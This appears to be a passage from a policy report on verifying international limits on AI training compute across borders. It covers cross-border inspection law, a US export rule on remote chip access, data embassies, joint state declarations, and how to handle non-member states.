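Article 19 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, requires members to let their authorities search computers on their territory. The authorities can extend a search to a second computer only if they believe the data they want is there, the data is lawfully accessible from the first computer, and the second computer is also on the state's territory. Police in A could therefore extend a search from the scheduler to a server across town, but not to the campuses in B or C. The convention concerns criminal investigations, so treaty inspectors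 couldn't use these powers directly.

Article 32 lets authorities access data across borders without the other state's permission in two cases. They may read publicly available data stored anywhere, and they may obtain private data stored in another member state if someone with lawful authority to disclose it gives lawful and voluntary consent.

If A, B and C were all members of the convention, the company could therefore consent to investigators in A opening the logs in B and C. The same provision wouldn't cover private checkpoints in D, which isn't a member. In 2014, the convention's committee issued guidance that also excludes data whose location is uncertain, as is common in cloud storage. An operator hiding a violation would be unlikely to consent anyway.

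EU antitrust law relies more on access than on location. A 2019 directive requires that national competition authorities have the right to obtain any information accessible to the company under inspection. The European Commission takes a similar approach in its own inspections, searching cloud services that the company uses. Under this approach, a search in A could cover the files in B, C and D in the example, because the company's engineers can open them.

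In April 2024, European Commission officials investigating foreign subsidies inspected the Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' mailboxes stored in China. The subsidiaries argued that they couldn't provide the data and that Chinese law prevented them from doing so. In August, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the inspection decision. This was an interim ruling in a subsidy case, but it suggests that storing records on a foreign server doesn't automatically protect them from inspection.

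National laws on access to data can conflict. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it abroad. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If country D had a law like China's, the company would have to break either D's law or A's.

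An AI agreement should make inspectors' access a condition of any training run, so that the parties don't have to argue over it during an inspection. A company that wanted to train across borders would agree beforehand to make its logs and checkpoints available to inspectors at an office in a member state.

Inspectors could check a remote checkpoint without copying all of it. If the company had filed a fingerprint for each megabyte of the file, inspectors could request 1,000 of those megabytes at random, which would take about 1.6 seconds to transfer at 5 Gbit/s. They would almost certainly notice if the company had altered 1% of the file. The check would confirm that the declared checkpoint existed, but not whether D had another copy or had trained it further.

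### The US rule on chips abroad

The closest thing in force to a cross-border rule on AI computing was set by one country, the United States. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, began requiring licenses for advanced chips in foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS's interim final rule on remote access to supercomputing capabilities reverses much of an older policy. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power over the cloud wasn't subject to export controls, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a third country to rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the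 new rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centers "wherever located". Supplying a data center with advanced chips can require a license if one of its customers, or that customer's ultimate parent company, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS also expects data centers to check whether people in those places directly or indirectly own or control a customer.

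US policy on chip sales already used the headquarters test. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that the test applies to exports to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a subsidiary's physical location makes no difference. The November rule extends the same idea from buying chips to renting them.

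A separate test covers the amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold equals

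12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s.

Only about 300 chips are needed if they are recent ones that run 2.5 times as fast. At the speed assumed earlier, 300 of these chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, so the rule covers training runs far smaller than the largest ones.

The computing can be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If A were China and the chips in the example fell under US controls, the campuses in B and C would together exceed the threshold more than a hundredfold, with or without the storage site in D.

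The duty can also arise after the original sale. If a data center in B first served local customers and later gave a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing, whoever made that transfer would need a license. Existing suppliers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. The rule requires "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so it doesn't cover a seller merely because a distant customer turns out to be Chinese.

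One remaining gap is that a customer could try to rent just under 300 recent chips from each of several unconnected providers. A run of 10^25 operations would take five such providers, and a run of 10^26 would take about 44. BIS might argue that copying a model among the providers links them, but the definition seems to describe facilities that operate as one system. Another gap is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops, which would be hard to police without knowing what the chips were doing.

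BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rules for a chip sent to Malaysia can therefore depend on who will use it.

The rule is good evidence that a government can combine customer nationality with a total across linked sites. It is a much weaker precedent for inspections, because it gives American officials no new right to enter a data center in B or C. BIS relies on its control over future chip supplies, and it threatens import restrictions or a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion. China couldn't use the same leverage against the United States, and a run on Chinese chips might fall outside the rule. The details may change, since BIS is taking public comments until January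 19, 2027.

### Data embassies

A government can also give up some of its power to inspect a building on its own land. Estonia keeps backups of important government records in a data center in Luxembourg. Under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017, Luxembourg's officials can't enter or search the rooms that hold them without Estonia's approval. The arrangement is called a data embassy, although it rests on this agreement and not on the ordinary law of diplomatic missions. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

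The immunity that protects backups of land registers, which pose little risk to an AI agreement, could also protect a training run. If C granted it to A for the 40,000-chip campus, inspections would require A's consent as well as the consent C gave in advance. If D kept the checkpoints in a data embassy in C, they would be on a member's territory but under a non-member's control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers this unusual situation. The member state with the site on its territory must take all necessary measures to arrange the inspection, as if it were both the inspected state and the Host State. If it fails, it need only show that it tried, as with facilities in non-member states. It would be safer for C never to grant D such immunity.

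Saudi Arabia has considered data embassies on a much larger scale. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until mid-May. The draft describes three arrangements:

- a private hub, which a foreign government would use for itself under an agreement that gives it immunities
- an extended hub, which a company would operate under the foreign country's law with that government's agreement
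- a virtual hub, in which a local provider would host customers' data under a chosen foreign country's law.

The law's status since the consultation is uncertain, so the draft is better treated as a proposal than as current practice. If Saudi Arabia joined an AI agreement and opened such hubs, each foreign government would need to accept inspections before its hub began operating. An AI agreement could set the same condition for any hosted data center above the agreement's registration limit. Host countries might object that immunity is what attracts foreign governments, but they could still offer immunity from searches unrelated to the agreement.

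### Joint declarations and advance consent

The members could require A, B and C to file matching declarations for each cross-border run. A would report the run's total compute and every site it used. B and C would each report the chip-hours used on their territory under the same coded customer name. Neither campus has enough chip-hours for a violation on its own, but adding the two reports together would reveal one.

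If A reported only one campus, its declaration would conflict with the reports from B and C. To hide the violation, A would have to persuade at least one other government to file a false report, or its company would have to rent the campuses under names that nobody connected. Joint declarations therefore work better against one dishonest state than against shell companies. They also take little enough effort to require for every large cross-border run.

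Checking those declarations requires advance consent. Without it, B could admit inspectors immediately while C spent a week on legal review. Even a gap of a few hours would give the operator time to move data out of C. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general rules give states up to 12 hours to get inspectors from the point of entry to the site.

Host states should therefore accept a common deadline as well as a common right of entry. The freeze on large transfers should start in every country at the same time.

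A host country might fear being blamed for another country's violation. The agreement could reduce that fear by holding A responsible for breaking the compute limit and the hosts, B and C, responsible for false reports or refused inspections. B and C would still share the blame for the violation if their records showed it and they did nothing.

Concentrating AI chips in fewer countries would make all of this easier. Scher and Thiergart point out that doing so, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. But concentration also gives the remaining hosts more bargaining power, and countries without chips may see the agreement as a way to keep them dependent.

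### Runs that include a non-member

Joint declarations can't fill the gap left by D, but the members could forbid any run from using chips or storing checkpoints in a non-member. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable ban. Since 2000, its members have been barred from trading the chemicals listed in its Schedule 2 with non-members.

A ban is easy to understand and gives D a reason to join. It also makes an undeclared checkpoint in D a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what D did with it. It would also burden some honest companies, which might have chosen D for cheap storage or as a backup against a power failure. If D had many chips and wealthy allies, the excluded countries could build a rival network instead of joining. The drafters would need to say whether the ban covers serving a finished model to users in D, which has little to do with training it.

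Members could instead allow links to D but treat everything sent over them as having left the monitored area. For the less restricted chemicals in Schedule 3, the convention permits exports to non-members if the receiving government certifies their use. A certificate would do little to protect a model checkpoint, because D could copy the checkpoint without anyone noticing. Members would have to assume that training might continue in D and leave room for that training under the limit.

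Suppose D has 10,000 chips as fast as those in B and C. They could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A run that sent its checkpoint to D would then have to stay below

2 × 10^26 − 3.1 × 10^25 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations

in the member states. But D doesn't have to stop after 90 days. In a year of about 360 days, its chips could perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the members could allow only about 8 × 10^25 beforehand. The allowance keeps shrinking with time, and it depends on an estimate of D's chips that no inspector has checked.

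Encrypting the checkpoint would help against theft by D's government, but the company from A could still send D the key if it wanted D to continue the run. For checkpoints and gradients, a ban is therefore the better choice unless D has too few chips to matter. Treating the link as an exit makes more sense for ordinary customer traffic, which members couldn't realistically forbid. Network taps in B and C could let inspectors check samples of that traffic for parts of a model.
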